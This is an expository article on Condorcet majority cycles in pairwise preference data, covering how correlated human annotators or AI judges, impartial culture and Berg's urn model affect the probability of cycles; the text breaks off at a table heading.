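# Majority cycles in pairwise preference data when raters are correlated

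## What are majority cycles and correlated raters?

A majority cycle occurs when most members of a group prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, described the pattern in a 1785 essay, and it is also called Condorcet's paradox. It can arise wherever several people or machines compare things two at a time, as when voters compare candidates, or when human annotators or AI judges compare chatbot answers. AI judges are language models that developers ask which of two answers is better. Developers use these human and AI verdicts to train other models, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim describe in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026).

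Condorcet's example needs only three voters and three options. Each voter has a perfectly orderly ranking:

| Voter | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A, by 2–1 | B, by 2–1 | C, by 2–1 |

Voters 1 and 3 form the majority for A over B, voters 1 and 2 the majority for B over C, and voters 2 and 3 the majority for C over A. No voter belongs to all three majorities, which is how three consistent rankings can produce a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the same example with thirds of a group in place of single voters, so each majority is two-thirds of the group, whatever its size. Large electorates seldom divide so evenly, and cycles in them are rare but possible.

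### Labels, margins and winners

A rater is anyone or anything that gives a preference, such as a voter, a human annotator or an AI judge. A pairwise label records which of two items a rater considers better. The margin of one item over another is the number of raters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. In Condorcet's example, the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A are all +1. A majority cycle is a sequence of three or more items in which each has a positive margin over the next and the last has a positive margin over the first. A Condorcet winner is an item with a positive margin over every other item.

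Usage of "Condorcet winner" varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also admits an item that only ties with some of its rivals. The strict definition, which requires an item to beat every rival, is more convenient for studying cycles, but under it a tie can also leave a group without a winner. Suppose one rater ranks the items A, B, C and a second ranks them B, A, C. Both A and B beat C by 2–0, but they tie with each other, so there is no Condorcet winner and no cycle. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) avoids ties by assuming an odd number of voters, which works as long as everyone expresses a preference on every pair. This assumption does not help with a dataset in which one pair has five labels and the next has four, because four labels can split evenly.

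With three items and no ties, a Condorcet winner exists exactly when there is no cycle. With four items, there can be both a Condorcet winner and a cycle among the other three. Suppose Condorcet's three voters are given a fourth item, D, which they all rank first, so that their rankings are DABC, DBCA and DCAB. D beats every other item 3–0, but A still beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2–1. This cycle doesn't matter if the goal is only to find the best item. It does matter if the goal is to score all four, because no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

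If no two items tie, every majority cycle includes three items that form a cycle themselves, so checking all triples is enough to find out whether a cycle exists. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle; if A beats C, then A, C and D do. Repeating this argument reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three. When there are ties, checking triples can miss a cycle. In the example above, if A ties with C and B ties with D, the cycle of four contains no cycle of three.

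### Inconsistent majorities and inconsistent raters

Preferences are transitive when preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. Condorcet's three voters all have transitive preferences, and only the majority's are intransitive. A single rater can also be intransitive, by labelling A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. This individual inconsistency differs from a majority cycle, although the two look identical in a table of results.

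Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, writes each rater's preferences as three signs, one for each of the pairs A–B, B–C and C–A, in that order. A plus means the rater prefers the first item of the pair, and a minus means the rater prefers the second. Of the eight possible patterns, six correspond to the six rankings of three items, and the other two, +++ and −−−, are the two directions of a cycle. Condorcet's voters have the patterns ++−, −++ and +−+. Each position has two pluses, so the majority's pattern is +++, a cycle that no individual voter has.

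Inconsistent raters can also produce a consistent majority. Suppose one rater has the pattern +++, another −−−, and a third ++−. The first two are each inconsistent, but their labels cancel out on every pair, so the majority follows the third rater's ranking of A, B, C. Counting individual inconsistencies is therefore a poor substitute for counting majority cycles. The remedies also differ, because an inconsistent rater may correct a label after a second look, whereas the cycle among Condorcet's voters would remain even if they rechecked and confirmed every label.

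### How raters come to be correlated

Condorcet's 1785 essay also contains his jury theorem, which concerns one yes-or-no question with a correct answer. If jurors judge independently, each with the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority verdict becomes more likely to be correct as the jury grows, and its probability of being correct approaches 1. A majority cycle involves at least three questions, which need not have correct answers, and it occurs when the majority answers cannot be combined into a consistent ranking. Independence is a concern in both subjects. Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, work out conditions under which the theorem still holds when jurors' votes depend on one another. Like the theorem, most measurements of correlation among AI judges concern whether the judges are right.

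Two raters are correlated when one rater's label helps to predict the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes that can align people who never meet, such as the same evidence, the same concepts and methods, or even the same noise or heat while they deliberate. These causes may affect a rater's whole ranking or only a single comparison, and that difference matters more for cycles than the strength of the correlation does.

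In the simplest case, raters hold similar rankings. Annotators who have studied the same guidelines may all favour short answers with sources, and AI judges that learned from much the same text may all rank the same answer first. These raters decide separately, but some rankings are more likely than others. Koehler and Mossel (2020) note in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* that a cycle is impossible when all raters hold the same ranking, since the majority then reproduces it.

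Raters may also influence one another. An annotator may see a colleague's label before choosing, or an AI judge may read the other judges' verdicts before giving its own. Koehler and Mossel mention friends, the mass media and polls as reasons to doubt that voters are independent. Raffaelli and Marsili, in *A Statistical Mechanics Model for the Emergence of Consensus*, distinguish three motives for conformity: people want to be like others, conforming makes life easier, or other people's choices carry information. Unlike similar taste, influence can make raters agree more often without making any ranking more popular overall. In Koehler and Mossel's model, each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, yet voters who interact disagree less often than independent voters would. Interviewing one voter from each of many such groups would therefore reveal no favourite ranking.

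Blocs and copies are a cruder form of dependence. One annotator may work under three accounts, or a developer may run one language model with two different prompts and count the results as two judges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the members of a group all mimic a few opinion leaders, the group's judgement is no more reliable than that of a few independent people. Researchers who study AI judges express this as an effective number of judges. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the panel provides about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels and found an average error correlation of 0.36, which gives an effective number of about 2.6. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

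That gap suggests that blocs follow model families, but the evidence is mixed. Hossain and colleagues built ten judges from five open-weight models with two prompts each and tested them on pairs of answers with trusted labels. On the UltraFeedback dataset, judges from the same family shared more errors than judges from different families. On RewardBench they shared slightly fewer, and the style of prompt made no difference. An analyst therefore has to measure the blocs in a panel rather than assume that they match model families. The effect of blocs on cycles also depends on how they divide the votes. If one consistent bloc has more than half of the votes, its ranking becomes the majority ranking and there is no cycle, but three equal blocs can reproduce Condorcet's example at any scale.

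The remaining form of dependence is a shared pair-specific error, a bias that pushes all raters the same way on one pair and is unrelated to their bias on other pairs. With human annotators, the cause might be a display fault that cuts off the end of one answer in a single comparison. With AI judges, it might be answer length. Suppose the judges choose the more accurate of two answers when their lengths are similar, but the longer one when their lengths differ greatly. Let A be the most accurate and shortest answer, C the least accurate and longest, and B in between on both counts. The judges all prefer A to B and B to C on accuracy, but C to A on length, which produces a unanimous cycle.

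If the raters instead all submit the ranking A, B, C, their majority preferences cannot form a cycle, whereas those of the previous group always do. Raters agree completely within each group, so any measure of how strongly they are correlated would treat the two groups alike.

AI judges share errors on particular items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a panel whose nine members were all wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. That panel assigned classification labels, but Hossain and colleagues tested preferences between answers. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each chose the trusted answer in 91–93% of RewardBench pairs, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Item difficulty does not seem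 to explain these shared errors, because the correlation among the leading models hardly changed after an adjustment for how hard the open-weight judges found each item.

These figures don't show which kind of dependence is present. When every judge wrongly prefers C to A, the judges may share a ranking that places C too high, in which case they will also overrate C against B and their preferences will stay consistent. Or the error may be confined to that one pair. Hossain and colleagues' data can be used to count shared errors but not to distinguish these explanations, because each item is a prompt with only one preferred and one rejected answer. Hossain and colleagues did find that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable.

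### Three ways to collect preferences

The rating task determines whether an individual rater's preferences can form a cycle. In a full-ranking design, each rater puts all the items in order, as on a ranked ballot. Each item is preferred only to those below it, so the pairwise preferences taken from one rater's ranking cannot form a cycle, even if the rater was careless.

In a complete pairwise design, every rater labels every pair separately, so a rater's labels may not fit a single ranking. With S items there are S(S − 1)/2 pairs and two possible labels for each, giving 2^(S(S−1)/2) possible sets of labels. Only S! of them (S × (S − 1) × … × 1) match a ranking, which is 6 out of 8 for three items, 24 out of 64 for four and 120 out of 1,024 for five. The share that match a ranking falls quickly as items are added, but an analyst can see any inconsistency because all of each rater's labels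 are recorded. Raffaelli and Marsili examine voters who must follow a ranking and voters who may vote in a cycle. They find that a transitive majority is much less likely among interacting voters when individual voters may vote in a cycle.

In a split-pair design, different raters label different pairs, so no rater has to label all 45 pairs that ten answers make. But a rater who sees only one pair out of three cannot reveal an inconsistency, so the analyst can neither exclude inconsistencies nor count them. Suppose that Condorcet's voter 1 labels only A–B, voter 2 only B–C and voter 3 only C–A. Their labels form a cycle, but the same labels would result if all three voters held the ranking A, B, C and voter 3 made a mistake.

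Splitting the pairs among raters also makes the kinds of correlation harder to tell apart. If only a bloc of like-minded raters labels A–C, their shared taste affects the margins in the same way as a shared error specific to that pair. Detecting a cycle of three also requires closed triples, meaning three items for the same prompt with labels on all three pairs, and many split-pair datasets may not have them.

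If the labels on each pair were independent coin tosses, with an odd number of labels per pair, all eight majority patterns for three items would be equally likely, and two of the eight, or 25%, would be cycles. If each rater instead independently draws a whole ranking, with all rankings equally likely (a model called impartial culture), Mossel calculates that the figure for a large group is about 8.8%. The figure is lower because each rater is consistent, so one who puts A over B and B over C must also put A over C. The margin correlation, ρ, measures the link this creates between pairs. It is the correlation between two of the three margins A–B, B–C and C–A, taken in that cyclic order. It differs from the error correlations in studies of AI judges, which are between raters rather than between pairs of items.

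## How often do cycles arise among independent raters?

Impartial culture, a model in which raters pick rankings at random, is the usual baseline for cycle rates. It has no popular items and no influence between raters, so every cycle in it comes from chance alone, and an analyst can compare other situations with it. Few people believe that real voters or annotators pick rankings this way.

### Three items

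Under impartial culture, each of the six rankings of A, B and C has probability 1/6. A rater's labels on A–B and B–C have the same sign in two rankings (++− and −−+) and opposite signs in the other four. If a plus counts as +1 and a minus as −1, the product of the two labels averages (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3. Each label has mean 0 and variance 1, so −1/3 is also their correlation. The other two pairs of labels have the same correlation. A margin is the sum of n independent raters' labels, so the variances and covariances of the margins are n times those of one rater's labels. The margin correlation ρ is therefore −1/3 for any number of raters.

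When n is large, the three margins are approximately jointly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Each has mean zero and standard deviation √n, and they depend on each other only through ρ. With 10,000 raters, the standard deviation is 100 votes, or 1% of the electorate. Impartial culture thus describes a population that is evenly divided on every pair, where majorities are small and due to chance.

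A cycle occurs when all three margins have the same sign. Let a, b and c be those signs. The expression (1 + ab + bc + ca)/4 equals 1 if the signs all agree and 0 if they don't, so its average is the chance of a cycle. For two Gaussian margins with correlation ρ, the product of the signs averages (2/π)·arcsin ρ. Substituting this for each of the three products gives

chance of a cycle = 1/4 + (3/2π)·arcsin ρ.

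Mossel derives the figure for impartial culture from the same identity. The general formula holds whenever the three margins are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and equal pairwise correlations.

| ρ | Chance of a cycle | When this happens |
|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 0 | The three margins always sum to zero |
| −1/3 | 8.77% | Impartial culture, many raters |
| 0 | 25% | The three margins are unrelated |

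Three equal correlations cannot be lower than −1/2. At that value the margins sum to zero, so they can't all be positive or all negative. Georges-Théodule Guilbaud published the 8.77% figure in 1952, and according to *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* he reached it without the central limit theorem.

At ρ = 0 the three majorities behave like independent coin flips. This can happen even if every rater has a perfectly consistent ranking. In a split-pair design, each rater labels only one pair, so no rater's consistency links one margin to another. If the raters draw their rankings from impartial culture, this design produces cycles in 25% of cases, compared with 8.77% when everyone in the same population ranks all three items. A dataset's baseline cycle rate therefore depends on how the pairs were assigned to raters as well as on the raters' preferences.

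The chance of a cycle also depends on the size of the panel. Three raters ranking A, B and C can submit 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings, which we assume are equally likely. For majorities to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each of these three preferences needs at least two votes, or six in all. No ranking contains more than two of the three preferences, so the raters must hold ABC, BCA and CAB, one each, which can happen in six ways. The opposite cycle adds another six, so the chance is 12/216, or 5.6%. It rises to 6.9% with five raters, 7.5% with seven and 8.2% with fifteen, and approaches 8.77% as the panel grows.

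### The cyclic and transitive parts of the margins

For any three options A, B and C, the margins A–B, B–C and C–A can each be split into a cyclic part and a transitive part. The cyclic part is the average of the three margins, so it is the same for every pair. The transitive part is the remainder, which sums to zero across the three pairs.

Suppose that eleven raters produce margins of +7 for A over B, +3 for B over C and −1 for C over A. The average is +3, so the cyclic part is +3, +3, +3 and the transitive part is +4, 0, −4. The transitive part equals the differences between the items' scores, where each item's score is the sum of its margins over the other items divided by the number of items. A scores 8/3, and B and C score −4/3 each. There is no cycle because the −4 on the last pair is larger in size than the +3, which makes that margin negative. With the same cyclic part and a transitive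 part of +2, 0, −2, the margins would be +5, +3 and +1, which is a cycle.

The three margins can also be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. The cyclic part lies along the direction (1, 1, 1), and the transitive part lies in the two directions at right angles to it. If the margins are equally correlated, the variance per rater is 1 + 2ρ in the cyclic direction and 1 − ρ in each transitive direction. Under impartial culture, ρ = −1/3, so these variances are 1/3 and 4/3. The main theorem in *An Analysis of Random Elections* gives them as 1/12 and 1/3 because labels there are counted as ±1/2 instead of ±1.

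The cyclic variance is small because each rater is consistent. A ranking has either two pluses and a minus or two minuses and a plus, so its three labels sum to +1 or −1, and its cyclic part is only +1/3 or −1/3 on each pair. The cyclic part is +1/3 for the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and −1/3 for their reversals. Condorcet's three voters hold ABC, BCA and CAB. Their transitive parts cancel, and their cyclic parts add up to a margin of +1 on each pair. One inconsistent rater with the pattern +++ has the same cyclic part as those three voters combined, and no transitive part.

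With unrelated coin flips, the variance is 1 in all three directions, so a third of the total variation is cyclic. Under impartial culture, the cyclic share is a ninth. This makes each of the two cyclic majority patterns less likely than under coin flips (4.4% instead of 12.5%) and each of the six rankings more likely (15.2% instead of 12.5%).

### More than three items

With more items, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls slowly and the chance of a fully transitive majority falls much faster. The figures below assume a large number of raters under impartial culture.

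| Items | Condorcet winner | Fully transitive majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| 4 | 82.5% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 74.9% | 52.7% |
| 10 | 51.1% | not given |

With four items, the gap of 8.5 percentage points between the two columns consists of cases in which one item beats the other three, which form a cycle. An evaluator who wants only the best of five answers will find a winner three times out of four, but one who wants a complete ranking will fail to get it almost half the time.

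The split into cyclic and transitive parts explains why cycles become more likely as items are added. S items need only S − 1 score differences, so there are S − 1 transitive directions, each with a variance of (S + 1)/3. The remaining (S − 1)(S − 2)/2 directions are cyclic, each with a variance of 1/3 regardless of S. Ten items have 9 transitive directions and 36 cyclic ones. Adding items therefore creates many more directions in which a cycle can arise, and a single cycle anywhere prevents a complete ranking.

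Hązła, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections*, put the chance of a Condorcet winner among 27 items at about 25.5%. They also quote Robert May's formula for this chance when the number of items S is large, √(8π·log S)/S, where log is the natural logarithm. The formula is more useful for the trend than for particular values, since it gives 34% for 27 items. Mossel (2009), in *Gaussian bounds for noise correlation of functions*, showed that the chance of a fully transitive majority shrinks far more quickly, like exp(−S^(5/3)) up to a constant in the exponent. The same paper showed that changing the voting rule would help little. For large S, no rule that compares items in pairs, treats the two items alike and gives no individual rater much influence can raise the chance of a unique overall winner much above the order of 1/S, and majority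 voting already comes close to that.

All these results assume many more raters than items. The reverse is common when a few people choose from a long list, such as friends looking for a holiday rental, an example from Sauermann (2022), *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*. Sauermann showed that with 2k − 1 raters and a large number S of items, the chance of a Condorcet winner under impartial culture is approximately a constant times S^(−(k−1)/k), where the constant depends on k. For three raters this is 2.78/√S, as May had already found, which is roughly a quarter for 100 items and just under 3% for 10,000. For five raters the chance falls as S^(−2/3), and for seven as S^(−3/4). Adding raters makes the decline steeper, and the exponent approaches −1, its value for large electorates apart from a logarithmic factor.

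*On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner* (Pittel, 2025) lets the number of raters and the number of items, S, grow together. If the number of raters is much larger than S^4, the chance of a Condorcet winner still tends to zero at least as fast as about 1/S, apart from logarithmic factors and an error term that shrinks as raters are added. This condition requires far more than 10,000 raters for ten items and far more than 100 million for a hundred. Pittel leaves open whether a weaker condition would suffice.

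Sauermann doubts that real groups of friends face such poor odds, because some rentals are better than others and most people's rankings will reflect that. The figures for many items apply to choices among equally good options.

### Near-ties

Under impartial culture, most contests are already close, with margins around √n votes. Hązła and colleagues studied the case where all the contests are much closer than that. With 10,000 raters, for example, √n is 100, and no margin might exceed ten votes. They proved that every possible pattern of majorities is then equally likely in the limit of many raters. For three items, this raises the chance of a cycle from 8.77% to 25%, although each rater still has a consistent ranking.

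This is because a Gaussian distribution is almost flat near its centre. The correlation of −1/3 makes some combinations of margins more likely than others, but the differences only become noticeable at distances comparable to √n. When all three margins are close to zero, the eight combinations of signs are about equally likely. With three items, only two of the contests need to be close, because when two margins are almost zero, the third is about equally likely to be positive or negative.

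Near-ties make cycles more likely, and the effect grows with the number of items. Among S near-tied items, the chance of a Condorcet winner is S/2^(S−1), and the chance of a fully transitive majority is S!/2^(S(S−1)/2). For five items, these chances are 31% and 12%, compared with 75% and 53% under impartial culture without the restriction to near-ties.

Hązła and colleagues describe this as the worst possible case. A particular set of three items can have a much higher chance of a cycle, but when there are many items, no more than about a quarter of all triples can be cycles. Every triple that isn't a cycle contains exactly one item that beats the other two. With S items, the number of such triples is smallest when all items win equally often, so that each beats about S/2 others and therefore about S²/8 pairs. That makes about S³/8 transitive triples out of a total of about S³/6, or three-quarters.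 Hązła and colleagues point out the same limit for sets of randomly made dice, where one die beats another if it tends to roll higher. The limit is higher for short lists, and with only three items, the single triple can be a cycle.

The 25% figure also applies only when there are many raters. With three raters, the closest possible result is a margin of one vote on every pair. This happens in 102 of the 216 combinations of rankings, and 12 of those (11.8%) produce cycles. That is about twice the 5.6% rate across all combinations, but well short of 25%.

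Under impartial culture, the probability of near-ties on every pair, with all margins far below √n, tends to zero as n grows. Hązła and colleagues argue that close elections may be more common in practice than under this model. For preference data, selection is the more immediate concern. If an analyst chooses triples because the raters were almost evenly divided on them, cycles will be more frequent than usual even if nothing is wrong with the labels.

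Aggregating in stages also raises the baseline chance of a cycle. Hązła and colleagues consider raters in groups of three, where each group takes its own majority and the final result is the majority of the groups. The chance of a cycle is then about 12.5%. Taking a majority within each group discards some information about how the raters' labels are linked, which weakens the correlation between a group's verdicts on two pairs from −1/3 to about −0.26. Substituting −0.26 for ρ in the formula gives the same 12.5%. If the individual raters' margins are also close to zero, the chance rises to 23.2%. It stays below 25% because a little correlation between the groups' verdicts remains even when the individual votes are nearly tied.

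### Is impartial culture the worst case?

Economists and political scientists often treat 8.77% as an upper limit on the chance of a cycle among three items. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) proved a precise version of this claim in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*. They use "culture" for the distribution from which every rater independently draws a preference. Their result applies to three items in the limit of infinitely many raters, and it covers cultures over weak orders, which are rankings that may contain ties. The culture's own majority preferences must also be transitive, with a tie counted as a preference in both directions. Under these conditions, no culture makes a cycle more likely than impartial culture does. Adding raters who are indifferent among all three items leaves the chance of a cycle unchanged, because they favor neither item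 in any pair.

Suppose a population with transitive preferences prefers A to B, even slightly. It must then also prefer A to C or C to B. A cycle from A to B to C and back to A would reverse one of those two preferences, and a cycle in the other direction would require B to beat A. As the sample grows, the chance that it reverses any of the population's preferences tends to zero, and so does the chance of a cycle. Tsetlin and colleagues calculate that if the population's margin is at least 10% of the electorate on every pair, a sample of 951 raters is enough to avoid a cycle among three items with a probability of at least 99.7%. This is a better reason to expect few cycles in large elections than the impartial-culture calculation, which applies only when the population is tied on all three pairs.

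The remaining populations are tied on every pair. If their members hold strict rankings, each member's three labels sum to +1 or −1, so the correlations between the three pairs of margins must sum to −1. The correlations need not be equal. The chance of a cycle is 1/4 plus 1/(2π) times the sum of their arcsines. Tsetlin and colleagues show that this chance is greatest when all three correlations are −1/3, as they are under impartial culture. At the other extreme, half of a population might hold the ranking ABC and the other half CBA. In any sample with an odd number of raters, a majority then holds one of the two rankings, so no cycle can occur. The correlations are 1, −1 and −1, and the formula gives a chance of zero.

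The requirement of infinitely many raters matters because a finite sample can contain a cycle even when the population's preferences are transitive. Tsetlin and colleagues describe a culture in which slightly more than half of raters hold the ranking ABC, and the rest divide equally between CAB and BCA. About three-quarters of this population prefer A to B, the same proportion prefer B to C, and slightly more than half prefer A to C. In a sample of, say, 1,001 raters, the first two majorities are practically certain to appear. But if the third is narrow enough, almost half of such samples will have a majority for C over A, and therefore a cycle. A large enough sample would almost certainly show the majority for A over C, but the narrower that majority is in the population, the more raters this takes.

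The rate can be even higher if majority preferences in the population don't have to be transitive. If each rater is equally likely to have any of the three rankings held by Condorcet's voters, the population has a majority cycle. Every rater adds +1/3 to the cyclic part on each pair, so a large sample reproduces the cycle almost every time. Sauermann proved that rankings of this kind, which start at a random item and follow a fixed circular order, give the lowest possible chance of a Condorcet winner for any number of items and any odd number of independent raters. With three such raters and three items, a cycle occurs 22% of the time, compared with 5.6% under impartial culture. Her result contradicts William Gehrlein's claim that balanced preferences are the worst case in general, but is consistent with the theorem of Tsetlin and colleagues, which excludes populations that already contain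 a cycle.

For more than three items, Tsetlin and colleagues only conjecture that impartial culture remains the worst case under the same conditions. They argue that the worst culture should leave every triple tied and treat all items alike. These arguments are plausible, but they considered a rigorous proof out of reach. The theorem also assumes that raters draw their preferences independently, so it does not cover models with dependent raters.

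Tsetlin and colleagues were partly responding to Bradford Jones and three co-authors, who in 1995 had tried to make the model more realistic by allowing indifference. Jones and his co-authors simulated raters who were equally likely to hold any of the 13 weak orders of three items (six strict rankings, six with one tie and one of complete indifference). With 1,000,001 raters, the rate of cycles fell from 8.8% to 5.6%. They took this as a sign that realistic preferences help explain why researchers seldom find cycles in practice.

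Ties reduce the cycle rate because they shrink the cyclic part of the margins relative to the transitive part. A rater who is indifferent between A and B but prefers both to C has labels of 0, +1 and −1, which sum to zero, so this rater adds only to the transitive part. With all 13 weak orders equally likely, ρ is −0.4 instead of −1/3, and the formula gives a cycle rate of about 5.4%, close to the simulated figure. Peter Fishburn and Gehrlein derived the effect of ties analytically in 1980.

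Tsetlin and colleagues accept the calculation but dispute the interpretation. In large samples, any other culture that meets their conditions produces cycles less often than impartial culture, whether or not it is more realistic. The population split between ABC and CBA has no indifferent raters, yet its cycle rate is zero. A cycle rate below 8.77% is therefore not, by itself, evidence for a model.

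## What happens when raters tend to hold the same rankings?

The worst-case theorem of Tsetlin and colleagues assumes that raters draw their rankings independently. In practice, raters with similar training tend to hold similar rankings. This usually makes cycles rarer, but how much rarer depends on why the raters agree. If they share a standard of quality and make independent mistakes, cycles disappear as the group grows. If their rankings only tend to be similar, with no ranking favoured in advance, even a very large group can have a cycle about one time in sixteen.

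### Berg's urn model

Sven Berg (1985), in *Paradox of voting under an urn model*, used an urn to model raters' tendency to hold the same rankings. The urn starts with six balls, one for each ranking of A, B and C. The first rater draws a ball at random, adopts its ranking, and returns the ball with α extra copies of it. Each later rater does the same. Each draw makes the same ranking more likely to come up again. For example, if the first rater draws ABC, the second draws ABC with probability (1 + α)/(6 + α) and each of the other five rankings with probability 1/(6 + α).

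When α = 0, the contents of the urn never change, and the model is impartial culture. When α = 1, the model is impartial anonymous culture, in which every tally is equally likely. A tally records how many raters hold each ranking, but not which raters hold it. Two raters can produce 21 tallies, six in which they share a ranking and 15 in which they differ. With α = 1, the chance that both hold ABC is 1/6 × 2/7 = 1/21. The chance that one holds ABC and the other BCA is 2 × 1/6 × 1/7, which is also 1/21. Under impartial culture, those two chances are 1/36 and 1/18.

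The urn model can apply even when raters don't copy earlier raters. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) points out that the order in which voters draw has no effect on the probability of a given set of votes. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010), in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences*, describe a second route to impartial anonymous culture. The population's shares of the six rankings are chosen at random, with every combination of shares equally likely, and the raters then draw independently from that population. This gives the same cycle probabilities as the urn. The model therefore also fits raters who never communicate but come from a population whose tastes the analyst doesn't know. With preference data, one can picture a new urn for every prompt, because opinion leans some way on each prompt but the direction varies between prompts.

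### An exact result for three raters

With three raters, the drawing rule gives the chance of a cycle directly. The formula below is a calculation made here, not a published result. A cycle requires the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, one each, or their three reversals, one each. Whatever the first rater draws, the second must draw one of the other two rankings in the same set, which has probability 2/(6 + α). The third must then draw the one that remains, which has probability 1/(6 + 2α). Multiplying the two gives

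chance of a cycle = 1/((3 + α)(6 + α)).

With three raters and three items, the probability of a majority cycle is 5.6% at α = 0, 3.6% at α = 1 and 0.9% at α = 6. The figure for α = 0 matches impartial culture, under which 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle. At α = 1, the 56 possible tallies are equally likely and two of them are cycles, which gives 1/28. Gehrlein and Fishburn's 1976 formula for impartial anonymous culture with an odd number n of raters, (n − 1)(n + 7)/(16(n + 2)(n + 4)), also gives 1/28 when n = 3.

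The result is easier to interpret in terms of the correlation r between two raters' labels on the same pair. With probability α/(6 + α), the second rater draws one of the extra copies and so agrees with the first on every pair. Otherwise the second rater draws one of the six original balls, and the two raters' labels are unrelated. Hence r = α/(6 + α), and since the order of drawing doesn't matter, the same value holds for any two raters. Substituting it into the formula gives

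chance of a cycle = (1 − r)²/(18(1 + r)).

When r is small, each percentage point of correlation lowers the chance of a cycle by about 3% of its value. A correlation of 0.1 reduces that chance from 5.6% to 4.1%, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 0.9%. Here r measures the correlation between raters' labels, so the error correlations that researchers report for AI judges should not be used in its place. The formula also depends on the urn model's assumption that similar raters share whole rankings.

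The same α gives a different correlation r depending on the number of items. With S items, the urn starts with S! balls, so r = α/(S! + α). *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) uses α = 10 in simulations with five candidates, which gives r = 0.08. With three candidates, the same α would give r = 0.63. Readers who compare simulations should therefore convert α to r first. The urn remains a standard way to generate artificial elections, and *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) includes it among its models.

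### Why large groups still have cycles

As the number of raters grows, the chance of a cycle approaches 8.77% under impartial culture and 6.25% under impartial anonymous culture. The correlation between raters in the second model lowers the limit but doesn't bring it to zero, because the shares of the six rankings stay random however many raters there are.

Under impartial culture, each ranking's share settles at one-sixth. In the urn with α = 1, the shares also settle, but at values that differ from run to run. The early draws largely determine these values because the urn holds few balls at that point, so each new ball changes the proportions a lot. After a thousand draws the urn holds 1,006 balls, and one more barely changes the proportions. In the limit, every combination of shares is equally likely. Adding raters makes estimates of the shares more precise but doesn't make the shares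 more equal.

The margins are therefore much wider than under impartial culture. In a large group, the standard deviation of a margin is about √r times the number of raters, or 38% of the group when α = 1. Under impartial culture with 10,000 raters, it is 1%. So the cycles that remain in a large urn-model group seldom depend on margins so narrow that a few more raters might reverse them.

Wilson and Pritchard (2007), in *Probability Calculations under the IAC Hypothesis*, calculate the 1/16 figure as a volume. The possible shares of the six rankings form a five-dimensional solid, and A is the Condorcet winner in 5/16 of it. B and C each win in another 5/16, and cycles occupy the remaining 1/16.

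A different derivation shows why this is lower than 8.77%. Pair each ranking with its reverse and define three leads: x is the number of raters with ABC minus the number with CBA, y is the number with BCA minus the number with ACB, and z is the number with CAB minus the number with BAC. The margins are then

- A over B: x − y + z
- B over C: x + y − z
- C over A: y + z − x.

All three margins are positive exactly when x, y and z could be the side lengths of a triangle, meaning that all three are positive and each is less than the sum of the other two. The opposite cycle occurs when −x, −y and −z meet the same conditions. In large groups under either model, the leads x, y and z behave like independent quantities, up to a common scale, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative. All three have the same sign a quarter of the time, so the chance of a cycle is a quarter of the chance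 that their absolute values could be the side lengths of a triangle.

Under impartial anonymous culture, the sizes of the leads follow an exponential distribution, like the waiting times until three unrelated accidents. For x to exceed y + z, it must first exceed y, which has probability 1/2. Exponential waits are memoryless, so the remainder of x then exceeds z with probability 1/2 as well. Each lead therefore has a 1/4 chance of exceeding the other two combined. Only one lead can do so at a time, so the three form a triangle with probability 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. A quarter of that, 1/16, is the probability of a majority cycle. Under impartial culture the leads are Gaussian, so very large values are less common and the triangle condition holds more often, 35.1% of the time.

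The urn model often gives one ranking such a large lead over its reverse that the other two leads cannot offset it. The margin correlation ρ does not reflect this, because it equals −1/3 in the urn model for every α, as it does under impartial culture. The formula for calculating the chance of a cycle from ρ requires Gaussian margins, but in large groups the urn model's margins are Gaussian only if α = 0.

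### Does dependence always lower the risk?

Gehrlein and Lepelley conclude that dependence among voters is a cause of the reduction from 8.77% to 6.25%. They reason that both models treat the candidates alike and leave every pair evenly balanced on average, so dependence is the remaining difference between the models. They also expect dependence to be linked with homogeneity, the tendency of preferences to cluster on a few rankings.

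The maximal culture condition, another model in the same literature, is a test of this conclusion. One fixes a whole number L and draws the number of raters with each ranking separately, with every value from 0 to L equally likely, so the group size varies, with an average of 3L. The shares of the rankings again stay random in large groups, so the raters are positively correlated, but only weakly, with two raters agreeing on a pair about 53% of the time. *Condorcet efficiencies under the maximal culture condition* (Gehrlein and Lepelley, 1999) gives a formula for the chance of a Condorcet winner, which approaches 109/120 as L grows. Cycles account for the other 11/120, or 9.17%, which is more than under impartial culture.

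| Model (large groups) | Correlation between raters | Leads can form a triangle | Chance of a cycle |
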